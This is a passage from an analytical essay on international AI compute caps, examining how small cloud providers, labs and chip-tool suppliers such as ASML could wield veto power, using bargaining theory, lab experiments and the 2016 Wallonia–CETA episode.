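A provider with 1,000 chips could supply enough compute in a month to exceed the lowest of these caps, but too little to threaten the highest. Its customers could rent the chips, and at $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁴ operations would cost them about $1.4 million.

A published training run suggests that the assumed speed is about right. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model in under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token of training text), the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per chip per second. This total is three times the strictest cap in the table and less than 1 per cent of the loosest.

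Whether D is indispensable depends on how much compute its 3 per cent share represents. If the relevant compute totals 10 million H100s, D has 300,000 and could reach 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 48 days. If the total is 100,000, D has 3,000 and would need 13 years.

The calculation assumes that all the chips work on one run without interruption, that fast connections link them, and that the people using them know how to train a large model. These assumptions exaggerate what a small provider could do, because a real provider has other customers and its chips may sit in several buildings. The calculation also leaves out compute spent after the initial training, so it overstates how effective the cap would be.

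Algorithmic progress may give a small provider that is harmless when a regime begins a practical veto later, even if the provider doesn't grow. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in a little over four and a half years. A thousand H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days. Replacing them with chips three times as fast would bring the date forward by a year. Lowering the cap in step with progress would keep permitted runs from becoming more dangerous, but more owners, including smaller ones, would then have enough compute to break it.

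MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s is consistent with this arithmetic. Sixteen H100s would take 18 days to perform 10²² operations, the monitoring threshold, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, which is forbidden.

Unlike Scher and colleagues, Belfield (2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*) would regulate only the largest training runs, so small actors are unimportant in his scheme. He expects frontier runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which no start-up, university or open-source group could raise, so the rules would concern only 5 to 10 companies. He adds that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if more compute stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread a run over distant data centres.

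### A small cloud provider

A few large companies own most AI compute. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies held about 80 per cent of the computing performance in their dataset, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The United States had about 75 per cent, China 15 per cent and all other countries the remaining 10 per cent. These shares are rough because the dataset covers perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and small private clusters are the easiest to miss.

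Small cloud providers matter to a regime mainly because of what they know about their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that providers could serve as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers by securing infrastructure, recording who uses large amounts of compute, verifying what customers claim about their work, and helping enforce the rules by withdrawing service. They would check customers much as banks do. A provider can usually see how many chips a customer rents and for how long without reading the customer's data, which may be enough to tell whether a run is approaching a threshold.

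If D refuses to report, a lab could train there unseen, or split a run between D and other providers so that no reporting provider sees all of it. A regulator that knows from sales records that D owns 1,000 H100s can still put an upper limit on the hidden training, because D's customers can perform at most about 3 × 10²⁴ operations on those chips in 90 days. That is 0.6 per cent of a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is small enough to ignore, but three times a cap of 10²⁴.

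Even then, the regime can usually get around the provider. If D operates in a member state, that state can legally require it to report. Belfield proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on accepting oversight, which would gradually make a provider that refuses uncompetitive. This would be slow because the chips D already owns will run for years, and it would work badly against a provider protected by a country that declined to join. In that case the regime needs the country's consent rather than the provider's, and the provider's size is of little use in predicting how hard that will be to get.

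### A small lab close behind the leaders

A small lab matters to a regime if it could soon build what the larger labs have agreed not to build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In late 2024, using a different method, Epoch had estimated a lag closer to a year. Benchmark scores can overstate the ability of a model that does well on familiar tests but badly on long, unfamiliar work, so the true lag may be greater. Some labs that publish open weights are also very large companies, so these estimates don't describe small labs alone.

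A pause gains the leading labs no more time than the closest outside lab needs to catch up. Suppose three labs stay outside, trailing by 3, 4 and 12 months. The pause then gains about 3 months. If the closest lab joins, the gain rises to only 4 months, because the second-closest is still outside. If both join, the gain rises to 12 months. Either could then reduce it by leaving, to 3 months if the closest lab left or 4 if the second-closest did.

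A lab that would add almost nothing by joining early can still, in practice, block most of the regime's benefit by staying out once the others have joined. Negotiators who value each lab by what it adds when it signs will undervalue those that join early, and may be surprised by how much the last lab can demand. The common objection that courting one lab is pointless when many others are at the same level holds only if the regime will leave those others out too.

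Most small labs rent compute, so a regime that included every provider with enough chips could get around an uncooperative lab by having those providers refuse to host a forbidden run. A lab that owns its cluster, or rents in a country outside the regime, is harder to stop. The regime would also have to act before an open-weight model is released, because nobody can recall it afterward. Cutting off the lab's chips a week later would prevent its next model but leave the released one on thousands of computers.

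### Why the United States needed Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

The clearest evidence on small but indispensable actors comes from the machines that make chips. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted alone at first, although the Netherlands and Japan made much of the equipment. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the two countries' combined share of the market for lithography steppers and scanners at more than 99 per cent in 2019. These machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Both ASML and Japan's Nikon make somewhat older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

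CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment it could no longer buy if the Netherlands and Japan both withheld help, but might need only a year or two if either country helped. The United States could therefore do without them for a short time, but in the long run both were indispensable to the policy because either could have undone it by filling the gap.

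A government that wants to deny a chipmaker a machine needs every seller to refuse, which makes an embargo a weakest-link goal. Each additional seller is one more actor whose consent the government must obtain. Supplying the machine is closer to a best-shot goal, since the chipmaker needs only one willing seller, and each additional seller weakens the others' leverage over it.

The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join in January 2023. Both had commercial reasons to hesitate because, like the Americans, they feared that foreign competitors would take their place in China, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament on 8 March of new controls on DUV machines, and that Japan announced controls on 23 types of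 equipment, to start in July. Neither government named China as the target or mentioned an agreement with Washington, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador in The Hague still warned that the decision would have consequences.

Their leverage was weaker than their market share suggests, because the United States might have been able to bypass them. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or components. ASML's machines contain American parts, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes their light sources. Bits&Chips (2023), a Dutch technology publication, concluded that the rule had made resistance futile. The Dutch could write their own controls and perhaps keep some flexibility, or let Washington write them. "Futile" may be too strong, because the Americans preferred a negotiated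 deal and had kept it confidential at their allies' request, which suggests that they valued willing cooperation.

In October 2023 Washington showed that it could bypass the Dutch government by restricting exports of two more ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, on the ground that they contained American components. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought the same models under its own licensing rules and adopted the American wording for the relevant parts, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reported. The Netherlands regained the authority to issue the licences, but largely kept the policy Washington had imposed.

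### American pressure since 2023

Chinese chipmakers adapted by buying DUV machines. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), they spent more than $13 billion on these machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are probably running in Chinese factories. Engineers can make advanced chips on this older equipment by exposing each wafer several times. The process is expensive and wastes more chips, but Huawei uses it to produce its Ascend AI processors.

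The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress on 2 April 2026, is meant to close this gap. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would also create a presumption against licences for spare parts and technical support for the facilities of five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

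US Congress' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give officials 150 days after enactment to certify that all allied supplier countries have matching controls. If the allies can't show progress by then, the Commerce Department would have to act unilaterally through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, according to *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from a co-sponsor's office. A conditional extension could add up to 90 days. An ally that refused would therefore delay the controls by at most about eight months, at least on paper.

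The Dutch government calls this reach beyond American borders "unacceptable" and prefers to judge exports case by case (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In early December the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The bill's sponsors still hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, and *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Senator Pete Ricketts's office as expecting it to be included.

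ASML has a lot to lose in China. The country provided 29.1 per cent of its sales in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. According to IO+, its finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent.

Dutch cooperation also now makes the most difference in servicing. Two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would affect them slowly. Without ASML's maintenance, however, the output of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Critics of the bill say that Chinese companies could take apart, modify and copy the machines they have. If the critics are right, withholding maintenance will provide less leverage once somebody has done it.

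The bypass is less certain to work again than the bill implies. It depends on ASML obeying Washington, and IO+ notes that China adopted decrees this year threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML disobeyed, the United States could withhold American parts. That would hurt ASML badly, but it would also interrupt the supply of machines to the factories that make Nvidia's chips. Washington therefore has a credible way to overrule the Netherlands on particular exports, but no easy way to replace ASML.

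### Pax Silica and the idea of a middle-power bloc

The United States also worries about indispensable suppliers. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply chains behind AI, with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The founding declaration was non-binding, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. The State Department said then that the partnership aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies", which VOA explains as reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

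On 15 November 2026 ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joining the original seven. The text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to "reducing excessive dependencies through diversified and trusted supply chains". The participants promise to cooperate in enforcing each country's own rules on sensitive technology and resolve to set up working groups, five of which have been proposed so far. The declaration sets no limits on AI development, so it isn't a safety regime. But if it succeeds, replacing a supplier will take less time, and the supplier's practical veto will end sooner.

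New chip factories in several countries could help a future compute cap by making it harder for one government to hold up the supply of chips. They could also complicate it, because a cap on chip production would have to include more governments.

Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, was among the ten signatories. Jacob Helberg, the American official leading the initiative, expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The European Union had joined Pax Silica itself in June. Critics in infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* called the move a capitulation that confirmed Europe's place on Washington's technological periphery.

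Some people would prefer these countries to organise among themselves. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos in January 2026 that middle powers negotiating alone with a dominant state do so from weakness and compete with each other to be the most accommodating. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, applies a similar idea to AI. It proposes that middle powers first accept limits among themselves, then use their combined economic weight to draw in others, eventually including the superpowers.

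Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, count the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among those that control key points in the chip supply chain. Forming a bloc would make these suppliers harder to bypass, though no more necessary to production, since chipmakers already need ASML's machines whether or not the Netherlands has partners. The United States can put pressure on one supplier with tolerable harm to itself, but a dispute with all five at once would endanger its own supply of AI chips.

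The bloc would be hard to keep together. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence, and a member that stopped cooperating with the others could expect a reward. Japan and the Netherlands also compete in DUV machines, so each would worry about losing customers to the other. The five could plausibly resist a demand they all disliked, but it is harder to believe they could force a training cap on a reluctant superpower.

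### The claim that a chip coalition needs no small outsider

MIRI argues that its proposed halt could succeed without worldwide membership, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Hardly anyone outside the coalition could build the hardware. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, TSMC makes almost all of them, and three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory they need. Belfield makes the same point by comparing the AI supply chain with nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

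This argument is strong for a small outsider with few chips and no important technology, but the coalition still needs small insiders. MIRI itself names Taiwan and the Netherlands, alongside the United States and China, as key participants because of their place in the supply chain. It also warns that a single reckless project outside the coalition could cancel out everyone else's restraint. The coalition can ignore latecomers only after it has secured the suppliers, so the suppliers have the most bargaining power while the coalition is forming.

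The claim also depends on how many chips stay outside the coalition and how high the cap is. If 20,000 H100s stayed outside, their owners would need about two years to perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which leaves time to find and stop them, but only a day and a half to perform 10²⁴. MIRI therefore says that countries with very large numbers of chips must join, and expects most of them to do so because they depend on trade with the United States or China.

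MIRI expects the stock of chips outside the coalition to shrink as they wear out. Suppose a fifth of them fail each year and the owners can't replace them. If algorithms outside the coalition improved threefold each year, the remaining chips could still do 2.4 times as much as the year before. Their total capability would shrink only if algorithms improved by less than 25 per cent a year. That is possible, because the threefold figure comes from a world in which thousands of researchers have plentiful compute, and MIRI thinks a country short of chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage. But researchers can emigrate and ideas spread easily. The fewer chips an outsider needs, the more the coalition has to rely on its ban on dangerous research, and compliance with that ban is much harder to verify than the location of a chip.

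## How indispensability becomes bargaining power

D can use its veto to refuse a deal, but how much it can get for agreeing depends on what each side would gain from the deal and what would happen without one. Suppose the three labs act as one party when bargaining with D. A working cap would be worth 99 units of money to the labs and 1 to D, and joining would cost D 4 in lost business and extra record-keeping.

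D would end up 3 worse off if it joined for nothing, so it needs a payment of at least 3. The labs would pay up to 99 rather than lose the cap, so any payment from 3 to 99 is acceptable to both. Their joint gain is 96 (the total benefit of 100 minus D's cost of 4) at any of these payments, and the payment only determines how they split it.

### Splitting the gain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way of picking one agreement from such a range. He started from the **disagreement point**, which is what each side gets if bargaining breaks down. Here that is zero for both, since there would be no cap and no payment. He then set out four conditions that a solution should satisfy:

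- The two sides leave no possible gain unclaimed.
- If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
- The units used to measure either side's satisfaction make no difference.
- Removing an option that they would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. Under it, the sides choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. With a payment of *p*, the labs gain 99 − *p* and D gains *p* − 3. The product (99 − *p*)(*p* − 3) is largest, at 2,304, when *p* is 51, which gives each side 48. At a payment of 41, the gains would be 58 and 38, and the product would be 2,204.

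D has 3 per cent of the compute and 1 per cent of the cap's benefit, but it gets half of the joint gain. Its size does not affect this split, because without an agreement the labs get nothing either.

The equal split assumes that an extra unit of money matters equally to a side that has gained little and one that has gained a lot. But a small company that badly needs the payment may care more about keeping the deal than improving it. If D's satisfaction rises only with the square root of its gain, Nash's rule gives a payment of 35 instead of 51.

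The split also depends on how patient each side is. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled two sides who take turns making offers while delay reduces the value of an agreement. He showed that fully rational bargainers would agree immediately, on terms that favour whichever side loses less by waiting. If offers can follow each other quickly, the sides divide the gain in inverse proportion to the rates at which they lose from delay. If the labs lose 3 per cent of their gain each month and D loses only 1 per cent, D gets three-quarters of the 96, and the payment is 75. If the rates are reversed, the payment is 27. If they are equal, the payment is 51, the same as in Nash's solution, which is one reason to take that solution seriously as a prediction and not just as a standard of fairness.

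### What happens if the labs can manage without D

Now suppose the labs can bypass D at a cost of 10, perhaps by buying the chips that D's customers would have used to evade the cap. The bypass is an **outside option**, which is what a side can get by leaving the talks and acting without the other. It would leave the labs with 89, while paying D 51 would leave them with only 48, so they would choose the bypass. To keep them in the talks, D has to accept a payment of no more than 10.

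A bypass costing 60 would leave the labs with 39, less than the 48 they get by paying D 51. D could therefore ignore a threat to use it, and the payment would stay at 51. Muthoo (2009), in *Outside Options*, gives a more familiar example, an economist negotiating her salary with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. If she and the first university would otherwise have agreed on 50,000, an offer of 40,000 elsewhere should not change her salary, while an offer of 60,000 should raise it to 60,000 and no further.

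The bypass can also be modeled as the disagreement point. If the talks fail, the labs have 89 after paying for the bypass, and D has 1, because it still benefits from the cap and no longer bears the cost of joining. Together they have 90, compared with 96 if they agree. Nash's rule splits the difference of 6 equally, so each side gains 3. The labs end up with 92, which means they pay D 7.

| Cost of the bypass to the labs | Payment if the bypass is an outside option | Payment if the bypass is the disagreement point |
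|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | 32 |
| 30 | 30 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

(Below 4 there is no deal to make, since bypassing D is cheaper than compensating it for joining.)

The two models differ in how the bypass comes about. In the outside-option model, the labs have to choose it, and they get nothing from it while they are still talking to D. Once D offers terms as good as the bypass, the labs have no reason to leave and can't get more by threatening to, so D keeps the whole saving of 6. In the disagreement-point model, the talks may collapse even though both sides want a deal, and the bypass then follows automatically. D would also lose from a collapse, so it has to give up part of the saving to make agreement more attractive to the labs.

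A draft rule can therefore change what D is paid without changing the cost of bypassing D. The payment is 10 if the labs only have the option of replacing D, but a payment nearer 7 is plausible if a law would have D replaced on a fixed date unless the parties had agreed by then. The MATCH Act would put the Dutch and Japanese governments under such a deadline.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticise using outside options as disagreement points. They tested that approach in the laboratory against the prediction that an outside option matters only when somebody would actually take it, and this prediction performed well. Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2015), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, experimentally compared versions of the two approaches for informal deals between people who are honest but face temptations. Their results also favoured a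 version of the outside-option model. So if AI labs can easily bypass a small actor, there is good reason to expect that actor to win only small concessions. A difficult bypass may have no effect, even if the labs mention it in every meeting.

### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

The labs may be making a mistake by bargaining as one. If four equal participants each have a veto and bargain separately, Nash's rule gives each of them a quarter of the gain, which is 24 in the example, so D's payment would be 27. If the three labs bargain as one party, D gets half the gain and the payment rises to 51. The labs' combined share falls from 72 to 48, or from 24 to 16 for each lab.

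John Harsanyi discussed this result in a 1977 book. Economists call it the joint-bargaining paradox because people usually expect to gain by uniting. The paradox arises because the merger removes two vetoes. Before the merger, D needed the consent of three labs, and each could demand something in return. Afterwards, D needs only one consent.

One objection is that a party made up of three labs should count three times. Nash's rule can give the merged party a weight of 3, in which case D gets a quarter again and the paradox disappears. The choice of weights should depend on whether the labs have given up their separate rights to refuse. If their joint negotiator has to take every offer back to three boards of directors, D still has to satisfy all three, and the labs would probably keep most of their advantage.

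Unity does help participants who can replace one another. When the cap needs D and any two labs, D gets everything in the core. If the labs commit to signing together or not at all, D faces a single partner that it can't replace, and D gets half under Nash's rule. *Bargaining and vetoing* (Sung, 2004) similarly treats a US president facing a united Congress as a two-player game, but needs three players when two equal parties divide Congress. Before negotiating through a joint representative, labs should therefore work out whether the regime needs all of them or only some.

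### Does it help to be small?

Being small can help an actor in bargaining if it means having little to lose. D's benefit from the cap is only 1, so failed talks would do it little harm. But suppose D would also suffer in the catastrophe that the cap is meant to prevent, which raises its benefit to 41. Its payment under Nash's rule then falls from 51 to 31. D would now gain 37 by joining for nothing, so a threat to walk away for good would be a bluff. It still gets a payment under Nash's rule because the labs would also lose if the talks failed. If the labs could credibly commit to paying nothing, D should join anyway.

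Dependence on the other side has a similar effect. If D would lose business worth 20 when talks failed, because its customers would move to providers inside a narrower agreement, the original payment of 51 falls to 41. (Threatening to take that business away as a punishment raises further questions about extortion.) Many small compute providers are in roughly this position. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, told investors before listing its shares in 2025 that Microsoft had provided 62 per cent of its 2024 revenue and that all its AI chips came from Nvidia. Such a provider could hardly hold out for long against a regime that Microsoft and Nvidia both wanted.

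Limited liability works in the opposite direction. A company's shareholders can lose at most what the company is worth. If a firm worth $500 million helps cause $1 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose only $500 million on their shares. The people who run the firm are also exposed to the damage and may care a great deal about it, but a board that considers only the share price will see less reason to compromise than the board of a much larger company.

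Small actors may also find it easier to limit their own ability to concede. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by being visibly unable to concede. A provider whose owners have publicly ruled out inspections, or a minister whose parliament has voted no, can say that only a better offer will get a deal. This tactic is dangerous if both sides try it, and the labs may not believe the commitment is permanent.

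Whether a good fallback is an advantage depends on the voting rule. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018), in *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, study groups in which a failure to agree may end negotiations and leave each member with a fixed amount. When agreement has to be unanimous, a member with a higher fixed amount gets more in equilibrium. Under any weaker rule, a higher amount can reduce what the member expects to get, because others prefer partners who will accept less. An actor that would lose little if the regime failed is therefore in a strong position if it has a veto, but the others may leave it out if it doesn't.

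An actor's size is a poor guide to how much it can demand for its cooperation. A small state with its own revenue and little fear of AI might wait years for a better offer, while a start-up equally important to the regime might run out of cash in six months.

### Models with a veto player

In most regimes some participants have a veto and others don't. *Voting and Vetoing* (Winter, 1996) models this case by adding a veto to Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 theory of bargaining in legislatures. In the simplest version, three participants, one of whom has a veto, divide a sum. A random draw with equal chances picks one of them to propose a division. The proposal passes if the veto player and at least one other participant vote for it. If it fails, the sum shrinks and they draw again.

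Let δ be the fraction of the sum that survives each delay, *V* the share that the veto player expects and *N* the share that each of the others expects. A proposer never offers a partner more than the partner could expect by waiting, which gives two equations:

*V* = ⅓(1 − δ*N*) + ⅔δ*V*

*N* = ⅓(1 − δ*V*) + ⅙δ*N*

When the veto player proposes, it pays one of the others δ*N* and keeps the rest. When one of the others proposes, it has to pay the veto player δ*V*, because nothing can pass without the veto player's consent. The ⅙ appears because each of the others has a one-in-two chance of being chosen as partner when the veto player proposes. The solution is *V* = (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ). The veto player expects 43 per cent of the sum if each delay destroys half of it, and 84 per cent if each delay destroys 5 per cent. As the loss from delay approaches zero, the veto player's share approaches the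 whole sum and the others' shares approach nothing, as in the core.

The veto player gets so much because the other two can replace each other and it can wait for a better offer. Winter therefore considers two remedies: setting a deadline and adding members without a veto. A deadline helps because, in the last vote, the veto player has no better offer to wait for. With the same three participants, no penalty for delay and a fixed last vote, the veto player expects 33 per cent if there is only one vote, 44 per cent if there are two and 54 per cent if there are three.

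In work published in 2000, the political scientist Nolan McCarty separated the right to veto from the right to propose. In this kind of model, a veto player's share depends heavily on how often it makes proposals. If each delay reduces the value at stake by 5 per cent, a veto player who makes one proposal in three expects 84 per cent, one who makes one in ten expects 54 per cent, and one who makes one in a hundred expects about 10 per cent. A veto player who can never propose gets nothing, because the others offer it only what it could gain by waiting, and waiting would bring another offer of the same kind. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews the basic model of presidential vetoes, in which one side also makes an offer that the other can only accept or reject.

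In the payment example, if the labs could make a single final offer, D would get 3 or slightly more. If D could make that offer instead, the labs would pay almost 99. But real participants can rarely stop a veto player from making proposals. A government with only a yes-or-no vote on a finished treaty can still tell the other governments what would change its vote.

### Bargaining over terms that stay in force

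Winter's model ends when the participants agree, but the members of a safety regime would have to revise its terms regularly. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) models this kind of repeated bargaining, with three participants dividing a sum in every period. A new division again needs the support of the veto player and one other participant. If a proposal fails, the previous division remains in force for another period.

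He finds an equilibrium in which the veto player gradually takes almost everything, whatever the starting point and however patient the participants are. Suppose the veto player and one of the others have half each, and the third has nothing. When the veto player proposes, it offers part of the richer participant's half to the one with nothing and keeps the rest. If δ, which now measures how much the participants care about the next period, is 0.75, the poorer participant accepts half of what the richer one held. The veto player goes from 50 to 75 per cent, and the next time it proposes it reaches 87.5. When one of the others proposes, the veto player keeps what it has, so its share never falls.

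The partner could hold out for more because it knows that a richer veto player will be harder to bargain with later, so patient participants demand more for their votes. At a δ of 0.5, the partner accepts only a quarter of what the richer participant held, and the veto player would jump from 50 to 87.5 per cent in one step.

Nunnari also finds that giving the veto player fewer chances to propose slows this process but does not stop it. The others are protected only if the veto player cannot propose at all. For a compute cap that its members renegotiate every year, the model implies that D could improve its terms at each revision by siding with whichever lab the current terms treat worst. But this result assumes that the members care only about dividing a fixed sum. If they also share an interest in keeping the cap effective, D has something to lose by reopening the terms too often.

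### Experiments on veto power

Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, tested Winter's model in the laboratory. Sung (2007), in *Experimental Economic Approaches on Trade Negotiations*, reports detailed results from their data and compares them with games from a related study. Groups of three students at Ohio State University divided $30. Everyone entered a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it. In some sessions one member had a veto, while in control sessions any two members could pass a proposal. Each failed vote reduced the money by either 5 or 50 per cent. The students played ten times in changing groups, and the experimenters paid them for one game chosen at random. Some returned for another session, and Sung reports the results for these experienced players separately.

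The table shows the average results. Sung gives the shares of the players without a veto, so the veto player's share is the remainder.

| Cost of each failed vote | Veto player's share in theory | Share among new players | Share among experienced players | Votes needed with a veto player (new / experienced) | Votes needed without one (new / experienced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 84% | 54% | 53% | 1.95 / 1.46 | 1.38 / 1.36 |
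| 50 per cent | 43% | 47% | 51% | 1.16 / 1.10 | 1.15 / 1.08 |

The theoretical shares in the table are solutions to the two equations above, which also appear in Sung's paper. Sung's table gives 91 and 60 per cent. Those figures would be right if the veto player made half of all proposals, but in the experiment each player's proposal had a one in three chance of being chosen. The correction matters in the 50 per cent games, where veto players received slightly more than the corrected prediction but clearly less than Sung's.

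In the 5 per cent games, veto players received far less than either calculation predicted, and nowhere near everything. They still took more than twice as much as each of the other players, so the veto was valuable. Sung suspects a sense of fairness is responsible, which seems likely. A student who rejects an insulting offer loses a few dollars at most, but companies and governments might accept an unfair deal more readily when billions are at stake, although their voters and shareholders also resent unfairness.

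The model predicts agreement at the first vote, but the experiments contradict it. In the 5 per cent games, where delay was cheap, inexperienced groups with a veto player needed almost two votes on average. That was 0.57 of a vote more than in the control games, and the extra delay cost the group about 3 per cent of its money. The veto made almost no difference to the number of votes when delay was expensive, and its effect also shrank when players had experience. Veto players in the 5 per cent games were less willing than players in the control games to accept a given share, while players without a veto were more willing. Those without a veto also tended to accept offers from each other more readily than equal offers from the veto player, as if forming an alliance, but this did them little good and disappeared with experience.

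Sung's comparison also includes games in which two players had five votes each and a third had one, but any two could win. The player with one vote took 32.5 per cent when the players were new and 36 per cent when they were experienced, close to the equal third that the theory predicts. D is in the same position under the 66 per cent quota, where it is interchangeable with a lab.

Nunnari tested his model on 96 students at the University of California San Diego. Groups of three, each with one veto player, divided 60 units worth $2 in every round, starting from a random division. After each round, a die roll decided whether the game continued, with a probability of 75 per cent in some sessions and 50 per cent in others. The higher probability made future rounds matter more, which simulated greater patience.

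As the theory predicts, veto players' shares rose over time, and rose more slowly in the patient groups. Once a veto player had at least two-thirds of the money, they kept at least that much in 97 or 98 per cent of the following rounds. Also as predicted, veto players proposed taking money from the better-off of the two other players and sharing it with the worse-off one. When these proposals passed, the veto player's share rose by an average of 7.7 units in patient groups and 12.8 in impatient groups.

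But the theory predicts that a nearly equal three-way division should collapse at once, and in any given round 80 per cent of them survived in the patient groups and 55 per cent in the impatient ones. The games lasted only four or two rounds on average, so they are weak evidence of what would happen over decades. Players in both experiments bargained only over money and could not talk to each other or make promises. The experiments support the claim that a veto is worth a lot when players lose little by waiting, but not the claim that its holder will take everything.

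### Wallonia and the EU–Canada trade agreement

Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking southern region of Belgium, had about 3.6 million people in 2016, or 0.7 per cent of the European Union's population. That October it held up the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement (CETA) between the EU and Canada, on which negotiations had begun in 2009.

Wallonia could block CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, because of two rules. The European Commission believed that the EU could conclude CETA on its own, but in July 2016, under pressure from member states, it proposed treating the deal as a "mixed" agreement, which all 28 national governments had to sign. Belgium's constitution gives the country's regions and language communities authority over some of the matters that CETA covers, so the federal government needed their consent to sign. The Walloon parliament refused on 14 October, by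 46 votes to 16. The Brussels region and Belgium's French-speaking community also withheld their consent, but Wallonia led the resistance.

Paul Magnette, the head of the Walloon government, said he wanted a better agreement and did not oppose trade with Canada. He objected above all to a special court in which foreign investors could bring claims against governments. He also asked for binding guarantees on farming, public services, and labour and environmental standards.

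Canada's trade minister, Chrystia Freeland, walked out of talks in the Walloon capital on 21 October. EU leaders pressed Belgium to settle by 24 October, and Magnette refused to negotiate under an ultimatum. Canada and the EU had planned to sign at a summit on 27 October, but it did not take place. The Belgian governments reached a compromise that day. The Walloon parliament approved it on 28 October, and the EU and Canada signed CETA on 30 October, three days late.

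The treaty itself stayed as it was. Wallonia's main gains were in a Belgian declaration attached to the signing:

- Belgium would ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the investment court was compatible with EU law.
- Belgian authorities, including the regions, could seek protection for farmers if imports under CETA disrupted the market.
- Wallonia and its Belgian allies stated that they did not intend to ratify the agreement with the investment court in its existing form, unless their parliaments decided otherwise.

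The EU and Canada also signed a joint statement interpreting CETA and affirming governments' right to regulate. Wallonia pushed to strengthen the statement, but not all of it was a concession to Wallonia, because the parties had begun drafting it earlier, partly to answer German and Austrian concerns. The request to the Court did not change CETA's investment court, because the judges found it compatible with EU law in 2019.

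Nobody can put exact figures on these gains. Still, nothing in the settlement resembles half the value of a trade agreement between the EU and Canada, which is roughly what an equal split between Wallonia and everybody else would suggest. One reason is that Wallonia did not ask for a share of the money. It wanted assurances about particular rules, and these cost the other governments little. (Romania and Bulgaria, which also had to sign, used the same weeks to obtain a Canadian promise of visa-free travel for their citizens.)

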